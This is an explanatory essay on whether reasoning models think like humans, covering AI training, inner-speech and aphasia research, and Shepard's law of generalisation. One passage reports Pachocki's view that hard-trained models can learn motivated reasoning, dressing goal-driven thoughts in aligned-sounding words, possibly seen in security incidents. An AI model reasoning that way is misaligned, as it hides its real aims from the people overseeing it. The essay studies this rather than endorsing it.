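# Do machines trained on human reasoning arrive at general laws of intelligence or at a cognition unlike ours?

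## The question and the positions people take

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate reasoning before it answers. OpenAI released the first widely known one, o1-preview, in 2024. Such models now write software, operate computers and solve open problems in mathematics. They learn first from a very large body of mostly human text, and then from reward for correct answers. Their written reasoning, called a chain of thought or trace, often reads like a person thinking aloud.

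Researchers disagree about what explains that resemblance. Some think hard problems push any capable system towards the same methods, so people and machines end up alike. Others attribute the resemblance to human habits that the machines absorbed from human text. A third group holds that only the wording is similar and that the underlying processes are unlike ours.

### Making a reasoning model

The first stage is pretraining. A neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights, takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of one) that might come next. The training procedure then changes the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Over trillions of tokens, this reduces the sum of −log p(next token | tokens so far). The formula has no term for reasoning or people, but the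 text is full of proofs, arguments and second thoughts, and a network that predicts such passages well must have some way of anticipating where they go.

Reinforcement learning comes next. Developers give the pretrained model problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and computer code. The model writes many attempts at each. When an attempt ends in the right answer, training makes the tokens in it more probable; when it ends in a wrong one, less. Suppose the problem is to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that 3 or 5 divides, but not both. An invented trace might run:

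> There are 33 multiples of 3, 20 multiples of 5 and 6 multiples of 15, so 33 + 20 − 6 = 47. Wait, that still counts the multiples of 15 once, and the question leaves them out. Subtracting 6 more gives 41. As a check, the numbers from 1 to 15 that qualify are 3, 5, 6, 9, 10 and 12, which makes six, and 5 + 3 − 2 = 6. The answer is 41.

In this kind of training, called outcome-based reinforcement learning, the reward depends only on the 41, not on the "Wait" or the check at the end. Andrea de Varda, a neuroscientist at MIT, says in MIT News' *The cost of thinking* that the models explore possible solutions themselves and that training reinforces whatever led to reward. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in a review of the year that Willison (2025) quotes, writes that models trained this way "spontaneously" develop strategies that look like reasoning to humans, such as breaking a problem into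 intermediate calculations and going back and forth until something works.

The word "spontaneously" needs qualifying, because the pretrained model had already seen many examples of human writers stopping, saying "wait" and correcting themselves. Reward made this habit more frequent but may not have created it. Nobody can tell from the trace alone whether the model borrowed the check from humans or whether any solver would discover it because checking improves results. Human influence also enters in other ways. Developers often train the model on curated human examples between pretraining and reinforcement learning, and engineers choose the mixture of problems. Some models learn by distillation, which means imitating another model's outputs, often its traces.

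### What it would mean for a machine to think like us

The neuroscientist David Marr argued in *Vision* (1982) that one can describe any system that handles information at three levels: what it computes, by which algorithm, and in what physical medium. If a customer pays for a £7.40 lunch with a £10 note, the shop has to compute the change, £2.60. One shopkeeper counts upwards from the price, putting down 10p to reach £7.50, 50p to reach £8 and two pound coins to reach £10. Another subtracts 7.40 from 10.00 on paper, column by column. They compute the same thing by different algorithms. An electronic till also subtracts digit by digit, though in binary, so its algorithm is closer to the second shopkeeper's than the first shopkeeper's is, despite the difference in physical medium.

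Mistakes and delays can reveal which algorithm is in use even when the answers agree. When making change, someone who counts up is liable to skip a coin, while someone who subtracts in columns is liable to forget to borrow. Much of the psychological evidence about reasoning models relies on this principle.

The 2023 LessWrong essay *LLM cognition is probably not human-like* uses an example from programming to argue against hasty comparisons between language models and people. A person can predict what a short Python program will print by stepping through its lines in their head. The Python interpreter gets the same output by translating the lines into machine instructions and executing them one at a time. Both arrive at the correct output through processes that have little in common.

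Calling a machine "alien" says very little unless the claim specifies a level. Reasoning models clearly differ from people at the physical level, because they run on silicon chips rather than brain tissue. The argument is about the other two levels, which concern what a model computes and the steps it takes. A model and a person who give the same answers to a set of test problems may still compute different things, if their answers differ on other problems. Even if they agree on every problem, they may get there by different steps. The model's trace does not reliably show its steps. According to MIT News, de Varda observed that traces often contain errors or nonsense even when the final answer is right, and he infers that the real computation probably takes place in some abstract, non-linguistic form.

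### Two questions and four answers

In a 2023 passage about ChatGPT that appears in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, Terrence Sejnowski, a pioneer of neural networks, asked, if it is not human intelligence, "what is the nature of their intelligence?" People who debate this usually conflate whether the machine is like us at a given level with why it is or isn't. A model might be like us through copying, because it learned from human output, or through independent convergence, because the problem and the limits on solving it favour the same solution even without copying. If machines are unlike us, they might still resemble one another, or they might also differ from each other.

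That gives four possible answers, and they predict different things.

| Answer | Models compared with people | Separately built models compared with each other | Effect of removing human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like through copying | Alike, even in habits that do nothing to solve the problem | Alike so far as they learned from similar text | The likeness to people fades |
| Human-like through independent convergence | Alike where the problem demands it, less so in arbitrary quirks | Alike | The likeness to people remains |
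| Unlike humans, alike across machines | Different | Alike, even with different data and designs | Models go on resembling one another |
| Unlike humans, different from machine to machine | Different | Different, depending on data, design and chance | Models stay different, perhaps more so |

Machines might differ from people but agree among themselves, a possibility left out of the usual choice between general laws of intelligence and an alien mind. Their cognition would be alien at the level of the algorithm but would still follow laws that hold for learners of their sort. The best method for a task depends on the solver's limits, and those of people and machines differ a great deal. The writer Jacob Cannell estimates in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* that a human brain, at about 10 tokens a second, processes some 10 billion tokens in a lifetime of learning, and that GPT-3, an OpenAI model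 from 2020, trained on about fifty times as much. A strategy that suits a learner with that much training data might be hopeless for a person, and vice versa.

The evidence will not separate these positions as cleanly as the table does. Today's models share much of their training text and most of their basic design, and some have learned from each other's reasoning traces, so agreement between them may only reflect what they have in common. The answer could also differ from one ability to another. A model could copy its turns of phrase from people but do arithmetic in a way no person does.

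### Who holds what, and why

Evelina Fedorenko, who leads the MIT laboratory where de Varda works, comes closest to the view that machines and humans converge independently. Her group found that reasoning models write most on the kinds of problem that take people longest. Fedorenko told MIT News that "the fact that there's some convergence is really quite striking", because the people who build these models want correct answers and do not care whether the models work like humans. The problems themselves might explain the likeness, but so might human text, since pretraining can carry a human pattern into a model without any engineer intending it. The lack of design therefore rules out deliberate imitation but not copying. Fedorenko and de Varda claim only that the models' approach is human-like in this one respect, and they still want to know whether models represent information as brains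 do.

Cannell goes much further, arguing that training on the internet distils human minds, at least in part. He is replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI. In Cannell's summary, Yudkowsky holds that the space of possible minds is vast, that human minds fill a tiny corner of it, and that an AI will land somewhere more or less at random. This is the starkest form of the fourth answer in the table. Cannell answers that a new network can learn to emulate networks we cannot open if it is trained on many examples of their inputs and outputs. He says human brains are such networks and the internet is a huge collection of their outputs, so for an AI trained on it, the size of the space of possible minds no longer matters. As evidence, he cites language models' human biases, their responses to flattery and priming, and their ability to write poems while stumbling over multiplication.

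Cannell also makes a similar-sounding but logically separate claim, that all intelligence relies on one kind of algorithm. This is roughly Bayesian inference, in which a system shifts its confidence towards the hypotheses that best predicted what it has seen. He thinks evolution arrived at this method more than once, engineers later arrived at it too, and the rest is a matter of computing power. This argument for independent convergence would apply even to a machine that had never been trained on human writing, whereas the distillation argument would not. Quintin Pope also combines the two arguments in his reply to Yudkowsky, *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. He argues that machine learning uses processes quite like the brain's and data like those people learn from, so AI should occupy a small region of the space of minds near our own. Both writers may be right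 that AI minds will resemble ours, but because they propose two causes at once, the human-like behaviour they cite cannot show which one produced it.

Cannell's readers raised a more basic objection, that a model can reproduce a human error without reproducing the cognition behind it. *LLM cognition is probably not human-like* argues more generally that a system can predict a process well without being structured like it. On this view, similar mistakes are weak evidence of similar cognition, because there are many ways to be wrong, and a model about as good at a task as an inattentive person will often go wrong in the same places. The essay concedes in a footnote that there are fewer ways to be right, and that different kinds of cognition may or may not converge as they become more accurate.

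The essay's best-known thought experiment imagines a language model that aliens have trained on their own internet. The essay leaves open whether this model would think like the aliens or predict their text by the same mechanisms our models use to predict ours. Each of the four answers implies a different outcome. If copying is right, each model resembles the civilisation that made it. If independent convergence is right, both models and both civilisations resemble one another. If machines have a common cognition of their own, the two models resemble each other more than either resembles its makers. If machine minds scatter, there is no consistent pattern of resemblance.

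The essay covers only how a model predicts the next token or the next few, and it explicitly excludes chain-of-thought reasoning. Its principle still applies to reasoning models, since a trace that reads like human thought does not establish a human-like process. Its conclusion that the cognition is probably *not* human-like is harder to extend to them, because a reasoning model works through thousands of tokens and can reread what it has written, and reward has shaped how it does so.

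In the discussion under the essay, the commenter whose example had prompted part of it proposed an experiment. The commenter noted that "GPT makes the mistakes of an inattentive human" could mean that GPT learned those mistakes from humans, or that a network and a brain making a snap judgement do the same sort of thing. To find out which, researchers could turn the output of a complex but predictable process with no human author into sound for a person and tokens for an untrained network. If both, after practice, failed to predict the output at the same points, copying could not be the reason. The essay's author was interested but doubted that any comparison of errors could settle the matter unless someone also examined the mechanisms that produced them.

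*An Alien Mind*, an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026), bases its argument on how AI is made. It describes AI as "grown more than designed", since training repeats a simple optimisation step an enormous number of times and produces something that, like a brain, cannot be fully described. Because this process differs fundamentally from the one that produced human intelligence, we cannot assume that a machine holds to human principles by default, or that it generalises from them (extends them to situations its training never covered) as a person would. Despite its title, the essay makes a claim only about what we can assume. The difference in origin does not prove that machines and people think differently, because different processes can arrive at the same result, as the till and the shopkeeper do.

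Pachocki does describe a way the likeness might wear off. His subject is alignment, the effort to make AI try to do the right thing by human standards. One method relies on pretraining and steers the model towards the well-behaved part of what it absorbed from human text. But if developers then train the model hard on difficult objectives, it can learn motivated reasoning, bending thoughts that sound aligned to fit the goal. In the table's terms, the model would start by copying people and drift away from them as reward takes over, while keeping the familiar vocabulary. Pachocki thinks recent security incidents involving another company's model probably showed this, which is suggestive but well short of a measurement.

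In *Animals vs Ghosts*, Karpathy (2025) argues that today's research is summoning ghosts, not building animals. By ghosts he means imperfect replicas, a statistical distillation of humanity's documents. A newborn zebra can run after its mother within minutes because evolution has already supplied most of the ability. Language models get their head start from internet text, through pretraining, which Karpathy calls "our crappy evolution". In *The space of minds*, Karpathy (2025) contrasts the pressures that shape animals and models. Natural selection shaped animals to survive among rivals, where failing at almost any task could mean death. Models are trained to imitate text, collect rewards on set tasks and win users' approval, and their abilities are uneven because they face no such penalty for failure.

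In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pressed Karpathy on the comparison between pretraining and evolution. Patel argued that evolution seems to pass on a way of learning, whereas pretraining passes on knowledge, because the human genome's three gigabytes or so are far too little to specify every connection in a brain. Karpathy partly agreed, but said pretraining also builds small internal algorithms for picking up patterns and solving problems. He would like to remove much of the knowledge and keep the algorithms, which he calls a cognitive core. If that can be done, copying might account for most of the knowledge and convergence for some of the algorithms. Karpathy also said he was surprised by how many analogies with people turn up when nobody is trying to build a brain. For instance, he compared what a model retains from training to a hazy memory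 of a book read a year ago, and the text in its context window to working memory.

So Karpathy does not fit in one row of the table. He thinks further training might make the ghosts more like animals, or they might diverge permanently and be to animals what planes are to birds. The plane comparison is also useful for explaining the neglected third answer, because planes and birds obey the same aerodynamics, but planes don't flap their wings and they look much like one another.

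Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, describes AI as an alien kind of intelligence despite its human training data, because the way these systems learn and reason is "really different from the way humans do it" (*Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?*, Quanta Magazine, 2026). Her claim is about the algorithms these systems use, but some of her evidence is about what they can and cannot do. In *Jagged Intelligence* (2026), she points out that a person's skill at one task usually predicts their skill at similar tasks, while in AI it often does not. She cites Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thinks that models generalise dramatically worse than people and that there is no easy fix.

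Mitchell's advice on method may matter more here than her verdict. She wants researchers to study AI as psychologists study babies and animals, which cannot explain themselves either. As a warning, she cites Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that answered sums by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was reading the questioner's face, and failed whenever he could not see the questioner or the questioner did not know the answer. Her modern parallel, reported in Quanta Magazine, is an AI system that did well on questions about scientific diagrams even when the experimenters withheld the diagrams. Psychologists distinguish performance, what a subject does on a test, from competence, what it is able to do. A student who has memorised a solution can perform well without being competent, and a competent student can freeze in the exam. The same caution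 applies to Mitchell's own position, since a strange failure does not prove that a model uses an alien algorithm, just as a correct answer does not prove that it uses a human one. She admits that nobody can yet look inside these models very well, and she places her hopes in the researchers who are trying to.

The answer also bears on whether a machine has a mind that matters morally. In *AI Consciousness: A Centrist Manifesto* (2025), the philosopher Jonathan Birch describes two problems. The first is that millions of people will soon attribute human-like consciousness to chatbots because of mimicry and role-play. The second is that AI might really achieve a profoundly alien kind of consciousness, and the theory of consciousness is too immature to tell us whether it has. Warnings about the first problem can worsen the second if people learn to dismiss every sign of a mind in a machine. How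 strongly a sign counts as evidence depends on where it comes from. If a model talks about pain because it copies human talk of pain, we would expect that talk whether or not the model feels anything. A likeness to humans would be stronger evidence if the machine had arrived at it independently, though only in capacities needed to solve the problems it faces. If the machine's algorithms are alien, a real mind might show none of the familiar signs, so their absence would be weak evidence against one. Birch already takes a side on the question by expecting any consciousness in AI to be radically unlike the human kind.

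## How much of human thinking gets into text

If reasoning models resemble people because they copied them, they must have learned human thinking from human text. Psychological evidence gives reasons to doubt both that people think mostly in words and that they write those words down. Both would have to be true for the models to have trained on humanity's internal monologue, as some people say they did.

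### Speech turned inward

Inner speech is talking to oneself silently in words. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough (2015), in *Inner Speech*, trace the leading account of its origin to the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who thought it begins as conversation. In his account, a parent talks a child through a task, the child later talks through it aloud when alone, and in time the talk becomes silent. The philosopher Buckner, in *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, gives the example of a rhyme that many cultures teach children for tying shoelaces. The loops are rabbit ears, and the rhyme helps a child keep the steps in order.

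John B. Watson, a founder of behaviourism, thought that self-directed speech just gets quieter until it becomes silent thought. Vygotsky believed that it changes form as it becomes silent. The thinker already knows the topic, so the grammar shrinks to something like notes, and words take on private meanings. In Alderson-Day and Fernyhough's example, "interview" would mean an appointment to anyone else, but to the person thinking it, the word might carry worry, hope and the need to prepare.

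Fernyhough later distinguished this condensed inner speech from an expanded kind, which keeps the sound and turn-taking of conversation. In his model, people use the condensed kind by default and expand it under stress or when a problem is hard. If he is right, even a perfect transcript of ordinary inner speech would be of limited use to a machine that learns by predicting text, because the words would leave out so much of the meaning.

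### How often people think in words

Russell Hurlburt, a psychologist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, studies inner experience by giving volunteers a beeper that goes off at random about six times on each day of sampling. They note what they were experiencing just before each beep, and an interviewer goes through the notes with them within 24 hours. Much of the interviewer's work is helping people tell whether "I was saying to myself that..." refers to actual words, because often they don't know at first. *Toward a Phenomenology of Inner Speaking* (Hurlburt, Heavey and Kelsey, 2013) describes a clear case of inner speaking, in which a driver notices a new restaurant and silently says "Thai food!"

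In a sample of 30 students, drawn to represent a larger group of 407, students reported inner speech at 26% of the moments when a beeper sounded. Five students reported none, while the highest rate was 75%, and a volunteer outside this sample reported it at 17 of 18 beeps. Each student contributed only about ten beeps, however, so reporting none doesn't show that a student never has inner speech. Someone who has it a tenth of the time would have about a 35% chance of reporting none in ten beeps.

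Alderson-Day and Fernyhough note that the method's long interviews may shape the experiences people report, and Brinthaupt, Morin and Uttl (2024), in *Comparing incomparables*, dispute Hurlburt's conclusion that questionnaires exaggerate how often people talk to themselves. But even if the true figure were double Hurlburt's, about half of the sampled moments would contain no inner speech. Hurlburt's results are also hard to reconcile with Vygotsky's view that inner speech is condensed, because his volunteers usually describe theirs as full sentences. Perhaps the most condensed kind no longer feels like speech, so they report it as something else.

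Nedergaard and Lupyan (2024) asked whether people with little inner speech perform differently from people with a lot. They recruited 46 low scorers and 47 high scorers from 1,037 people who had filled in a questionnaire, and gave both groups four tasks.

| Task | Less inner speech | More inner speech | Reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling five dissimilar words in order | 3.69 words correct | 4.19 words correct | Yes |
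| Judging whether the names of two pictures rhyme (rhymes with similar spelling) | 84.5% correct | 92.0% correct | Yes |
| Alternating between adding and subtracting 3, with no reminder | 93.2% correct | 94.6% correct | No |
| Comparing silhouettes of cats and dogs | 95.5% correct | 95.6% correct | No |

Across all the word lists, the standardised effect on memory was small (0.17). For rhymes, each extra point on the questionnaire's verbal scale was associated with about 1.4 times the odds of a correct answer. Both gaps disappeared among people who said they had talked aloud during the task. The two null results are tentative because a sample of this size can reliably detect only medium to large effects. People may also find substitutes for inner speech. Nedergaard told the University of Copenhagen (2024) that some participants tapped their index finger for one type of task and their middle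 finger for another.

Nedergaard and Lupyan also conclude that some people have no inner speech, which a published commentary, *Are There Really People With No Inner Voice?*, calls unfounded. Whether these people have none or just very little makes little difference to the copying argument. People with very little inner speech also write emails and essays, and training a model on that text cannot amount to training it on their inner monologue, because they hardly had one.

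### Reasoning without language

Even people who hear a constant inner voice may not be using it to think. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) first cites evidence from aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage. Some people with severe aphasia have lost much of their grammar and vocabulary but can still solve mathematical problems, reason about causes and work out what someone else believes. In one test described in the New York Times (2024), people with aphasia who are shown 123 followed by 321 can recognise that 456 should be followed by 654.

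The second line of evidence comes from brain scans of healthy people. Researchers find each person's language network, a set of areas mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes, by comparing activity during sentences with activity during strings of made-up words. These areas show almost no response when the person does arithmetic, solves logic problems or reads computer code. Language can also be close to typical when reasoning is impaired, as in people with Williams syndrome, who have an intellectual disability.

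Logic was an obvious place to look for an exception because logical arguments resemble sentences. In *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026) asked volunteers to find the rule that turned one list of numbers into another, such as 5, 7 into 7, 5, 7. Other volunteers judged whether conclusions followed from premises. The researchers compared hard deductions with easy ones that took similar reading, so that any extra activity would reflect the logic rather than the words. The language network showed little or no extra response. Two people with severe aphasia, who did no better than chance at understanding sentences, scored 25 and 26 out of 30 on a test of visual patterns. In MIT's *Separating logic and language*, Kean said the result "really upends" the theory that people need language to work out symbolic rules.

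Finding the rules engaged the multiple demand network, a group of brain areas that respond to many kinds of mental effort. Deduction engaged regions outside both that network and the language network. *A human brain network specialized for abstract formal reasoning* also describes frontal areas for such reasoning that are separate from both networks.

Watumull rejects this conclusion in *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*, a direct reply to Fedorenko and colleagues, and maintains that language creates thoughts, primarily for communicating with oneself. Kean and colleagues list two empirical objections. People with aphasia whose language is worse also tend to do worse on other cognitive tasks, and people often do worse at a task while their inner voice is busy repeating something. Buckner cites experiments in which adults who had to repeat sentences became worse at orienting themselves when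 this required combining the geometry of a space with other cues.

Fedorenko and colleagues answer the first objection by noting that the language areas lie close to areas that support reasoning, so a stroke can easily damage both. On the second, they say that researchers cannot always attribute such effects to the language network. Aphasia is also an imperfect test, because people who lose the ability to speak may still have inner speech. Most participants in the pilot study *Inner speech in the daily lives of people with aphasia* reported frequent inner speech, so it matters that Kean and colleagues' two patients could not understand sentences either.

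The evidence seems strong that an adult *can* reason without language. It is much weaker against the idea that words often help. That idea would fit Nedergaard and Lupyan's finding that talking aloud closed the gaps. The evidence also leaves largely open what role language plays in the development of children's reasoning. Deaf children whose families do not sign can go for years with almost no language. They can still learn mathematics and reason through chains of cause and effect, but some kinds of reasoning develop late.

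### What people can report

Researchers can record people's thinking by asking them to think aloud as they work. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, who developed the theory of this method in *Protocol Analysis* (1984), argued that people can report whatever is passing through working memory, the small amount of information a person holds in mind at once. If that information is already in words, saying it aloud does little to change the person's thinking, but putting an image into words takes time. Asking people to explain themselves is more likely to change their thinking, because they have to consider things they would otherwise have ignored.

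As people practise a skill, they become less able to report the steps in their thinking. An adult adding 48 and 36 might say "eight and six is fourteen, carry the one", but could not say how they got fourteen. Ericsson and Simon explain that well-practised steps run without leaving intermediate results in working memory, so the speaker has nothing to report. A transcript of an expert thinking aloud therefore has its biggest gaps where the expert is most fluent.

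People readily fill such gaps when asked why they did something. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported asking shoppers at a stall to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Shoppers favoured pairs further to the right, choosing the rightmost 40% of the time and the leftmost 12%. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied it when the researchers suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their own behaviour with plausible theories about why anyone would act that way, and mistake these theories for memories.

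Ericsson and Simon replied that this was a poor test of think-aloud reports, because the shoppers were explaining a cause after the event, and that cause had probably never entered their minds. The reply is fair, but it doesn't show that text on the internet records human thought. Think-aloud transcripts are rare outside laboratories, where researchers now compare them with model traces, while ordinary writing is full of reasons that people gave afterwards. A model trained on such writing learns how people justify their choices, and some of those justifications will be as wrong as the shoppers'.

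### What reaches the page

Pretraining text consists largely of finished work, such as articles, manuals, essays and proofs, along with a great deal of conversation. A small share records thinking in progress, as when programmers hunt for bugs in public forum threads or teachers post worked solutions, but even these writers have readers in mind.

A written proof can leave out the reasoning that produced it. A textbook proof that 3x + 1 approaches 7 as x approaches 2 typically opens with "Given ε > 0, let δ = ε/3", where ε is how close the result must be to 7 and δ is how close x must be to 2. To a beginner, the ε/3 seems to come from nowhere. The author found it by working backwards. The distance between 3x + 1 and 7 is 3 times the distance between x and 2, so keeping the first below ε means keeping the second below ε/3. The author then wrote the argument forwards and left out these steps.

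Fedorenko and colleagues point out that language lets speakers keep messages short by skipping whatever their listeners already know. Writers are therefore least likely to spell out the steps that every competent reader takes without help, and those may be the steps a machine most needs to learn. But a good enough learner might be able to fill them in, as readers do.

Commenters on AI forums disagree about whether training on text counts as training on human thoughts. Sceptics say that language expresses a thought but isn't the thought itself, since otherwise nobody would struggle to find the right words, and that most thoughts are never expressed. Their opponents answer that a photograph isn't the scene either, yet a network that has processed enough photographs can infer the three-dimensional structure of the world, and enough text should let a network infer thoughts in the same way. They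 add that people learn from one another's words without direct access to one another's thoughts. The sceptics reply that inferring a thing is very different from being that thing, as when a network infers physics from pictures.

A little notation helps to separate what each side has right. Call a piece of text X and the thought behind it Z. The probability that a person writes X is

p(X) = Σ p(Z) p(X | Z),

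a sum, over every thought they might have had, of the chance of that thought times the chance that it leads to X. Pretraining rewards a model for getting p(X) right. But many different sets of thoughts can add up to the same p(X), and the reward is the same for all of them. Suppose an email gives the price of six £17 tickets as £102. One person gets there by adding 60 and 42, another by taking 18 from 120. The email contains only the 102, and a network could learn to predict it by either method or by one that no person uses.

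So a good predictor probably does have to infer something that serves the same function as thought, as the optimists say, but this may differ from what the writer thought. More text can narrow the options. If the email had said £62, for example, that would have been some evidence that the writer multiplied in columns and forgot a carry. But few such mistakes appear in writing, because people correct many of their slips before anyone sees them. Text also doesn't show how long each step took.

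### Putting the thoughts back

Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, tried to reconstruct the thinking that written text leaves out. They regard web text as the compressed result of a much longer thought process, and suggest this may be why language models need so much more text than people do. They cut mathematical web pages into passages and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write out the background knowledge and reasoning that might lie behind each one. One page was a tutorial on principal component analysis, a method for simplifying data. Its author tells readers to shift the data so that the average is zero, but says little about why. GPT-4o-mini added an explanation that without the shift, the variances would be skewed and the method would pick misleading directions.

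The researchers then continued pretraining a model with 1.1 billion weights on the passages and thoughts together. A coin flip decided which came first in each pair. When the thought came first, the model was trained to generate a thought and then a passage, which amounts to learning the joint probability p(Z, X). When the passage came first, the model was trained to infer the thought behind it, or q(Z | X).

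On MATH, a collection of competition problems, a model trained on the raw pages scored 5.7%, one trained on the pages with the inferred thoughts added scored 25.4%, and one trained on step-by-step paraphrases of the pages scored 19.4%. Paraphrasing alone was therefore enough for about 14 of the 20 points gained, and inserting thoughts into the original text added another 6. Some of the improvement may also come from GPT-4o-mini's own knowledge passing to the smaller model. To test what was possible without a stronger teacher, Ruan and colleagues gave a small model a little initial supervision, then had it repeatedly write its own thoughts and train on them. It sampled several candidate thoughts for each passage, and the method favoured those that best accounted for the text. The model improved over at least three rounds and clearly outperformed models trained on the raw pages.

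The experiment is good evidence that web pages leave out reasoning a learner could use. It doesn't show whether the researchers recovered what the pages' writers had been thinking, because they had no record of those thoughts and judged their reconstructions, the Z in the equation, by how much they helped. The inserted passages are tidy explanations, but someone writing a tutorial may have thought in fragments or pictures, or remembered the step from a lecture.

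Buckner asks what talking to oneself is good for. He doubts that a language model on its own resembles a human mind, and calls such models "agent smoothies" because they blend the words of millions of writers with different views. He would rather treat one as a model of the human language faculty and use it as inner speech in a larger system that also has memory, perception and goals. In Google's Inner Monologue robot, other programs gave a language model plain English descriptions of what was in the robot's camera view and whether its last action had worked. When a block proved too heavy to lift, the model proposed finding a lighter one. Another system, Tree of Thoughts, had GPT-4 write out several possible next steps, judge them and continue from the promising ones. In a puzzle where players must make 24 from four given numbers, this raised GPT-4's success rate from 7.3% to 74%.

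Both systems predate reasoning models, and neither had to learn from recordings of anyone's inner voice. Buckner draws on the philosopher Andy Clark, who lists ways words can help a thinker, including holding information in memory, directing attention, and keeping an intermediate result in a form the next step can use. Any system that cannot finish a problem in one step could use such help. This somewhat supports independent convergence, at least for the habit of writing things out for oneself, though the words come from people.

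Vygotsky's account of inner speech makes its absence from public text less of an obstacle than it might seem. He argued that children learn to talk with other people and then turn that talk on themselves, so they never need to hear anyone else's inner speech. A model follows a roughly similar route when it learns from public text and reward then teaches it to write for its own use. But children can already solve problems without words before they learn to talk.

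## Theoretical arguments for and against convergence

A system that cannot solve a problem in one step will do better if it can store intermediate results, whether or not it has ever processed human language. Several other arguments also start from a problem, or from limits on solving it, and derive something that every good solver must share. If these arguments succeed, they give us reason to think independent convergence is likely before we examine any model. But each argument applies only at certain levels of description, and most do not determine which algorithm a solver uses.

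### A candidate law

A law of intelligence would hold for any mind, whatever its material and history. The best-known candidate is the universal law of generalisation, which the psychologist Roger Shepard proposed in 1987 and developed in *Perceptual-cognitive universals as reflections of the world* (2001). It concerns a problem that every learner faces. A bird that falls ill after eating a butterfly will never meet that exact butterfly again, so it has to decide which others to avoid. According to Shepard's law, the chance of treating two things alike falls exponentially with the distance between them:

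g(d) = exp(−kd)

Here d is psychological distance and k sets how steeply the chance falls as distance grows. Each equal step cuts the chance by the same fraction. If the bird avoids half of the butterflies one step away, it avoids a quarter of those two steps away and an eighth of those three steps away.

Psychological distance is distance on a map of how alike things seem. To make the map, researchers collect similarity judgements or count how often a subject confuses two things, and a computer then places more similar pairs closer together. The method assumes that similarity falls with distance but doesn't assume the shape of the curve, so the exponential shape is a finding. Distances on the map can differ from physical differences. For example, red and violet light are at opposite ends of the visible spectrum, but people see them as fairly similar, so hues form a circle on the map.

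Shepard derived the curve from the learner's uncertainty about how far a kind extends. Suppose a bird knows that the poisonous kind of butterfly covers a stretch of the map that includes the one it ate, but not how wide the stretch is. Take a map with one dimension and widths of 2, 4 or 8 units, all equally likely. A butterfly 1 unit away then has a 71% chance of belonging to the poisonous kind. The chance is 42% at 2 units, 17% at 4 and 8% at 6, because only the wider stretches reach that far. An exponential curve that passes through 42% at 2 units gives nearly the same values, 17% at 4 and 7% at 6. Shepard found that the shape depends very little on which widths the learner expects. He suggested that the law may hold wherever advanced life has evolved, since things presumably come in kinds throughout the universe.

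The curve appears in colour data from people and pigeons. *Shepard's Universal Law Supported by Honeybees in Spatial Generalization* reports it in bees that had learned the position of a reward relative to a landmark. Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues (2023), in *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli*, tested it on photographs of animals, fruits and vegetables, using 605,019 human judgements. Some participants rated how similar two pictures were. Others read that the animal in one picture had a made-up enzyme and rated how likely the animal in the other was to have it too. After correction for noise in the ratings, the exponential curve correlated with the data at 0.96 on average. It fitted the similarity ratings better than a straight line did, though other curves fitted almost as well.

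Shepard's derivation assumes a learner that reasons about kinds. Chris Sims, in *Efficient coding explains the universal law of generalization in human perception* (2018), derived the same curve without assuming anything about kinds or brains. He treats perception as a channel that can carry only so many bits. When the input is x, the system perceives y with probability p(y | x), and each confusion has a cost L(x, y). Information theory gives the channel with the lowest average cost for its capacity:

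p(y | x) = q(y) exp(sL(x, y)) / Z(x)

Here q(y) is how often the system perceives y overall, Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1, and s is a negative number that depends on the capacity. Shepard measured generalisation between x and y as

G = √[ p(y | x) p(x | y) / ( p(x | x) p(y | y) ) ].

Substituting the first formula into the second cancels every q and Z. If the loss L is the same for mistaking x for y as for mistaking y for x, and is zero for a correct perception, the result is G = exp(sL(x, y)). This is Shepard's law with loss in place of distance.

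The derivation makes predictions that Shepard's does not. The curve should change slope in a predictable way when noise reduces the information getting through, and Sims confirmed this with old data on people identifying consonants through six levels of static. Generalisation should become lopsided if overestimates are penalised more than underestimates, and it did when people judging loudness lost more points for guessing too high. The law should also hold for machines, so Sims tested JPEG, the standard method of compressing photographs, by counting how often it turned one shade of grey into another. These confusions fell off exponentially with distance, measured in the terms JPEG uses to encode images.

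The JPEG result is good evidence that the law is general, but it also shows that a system can follow the law without having a human-like mind. The law specifies how generalisation falls with distance but not which things are close together, so a machine could follow it perfectly while placing mushrooms nearer to umbrellas than to truffles.

The curve is not enough to identify its cause, because there are still other ways to derive it. *Measurement invariance explains the universal law of generalization for psychological perception* (Frank, 2018) derives it from properties that any sensible scale of measurement must have, and notes that exceptions often follow a bell curve. *The Generalized Universal Law of Generalization* (Chater and Vitányi, 2003) derives it without the map. It defines the distance between two items as the length of the shortest computer program that turns each into the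 other, which also works for items too complicated to place on a simple map.

Nurisso, Fernando and colleagues (2025), in *Bound by semanticity*, propose another law, about a trade-off. Suppose a system counts a fraction b of all possible items as similar to any given item, and makes no finer distinctions. It looks at two items and then a third. If the third is new, the system must pick the closer of the first two, which tests generalisation. If the third repeats one of the first two, it must say which, which tests identification. For items spread evenly over the map, the chances of success are

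generalisation = ½ + b − b²  and  identification = 1 − b/2.

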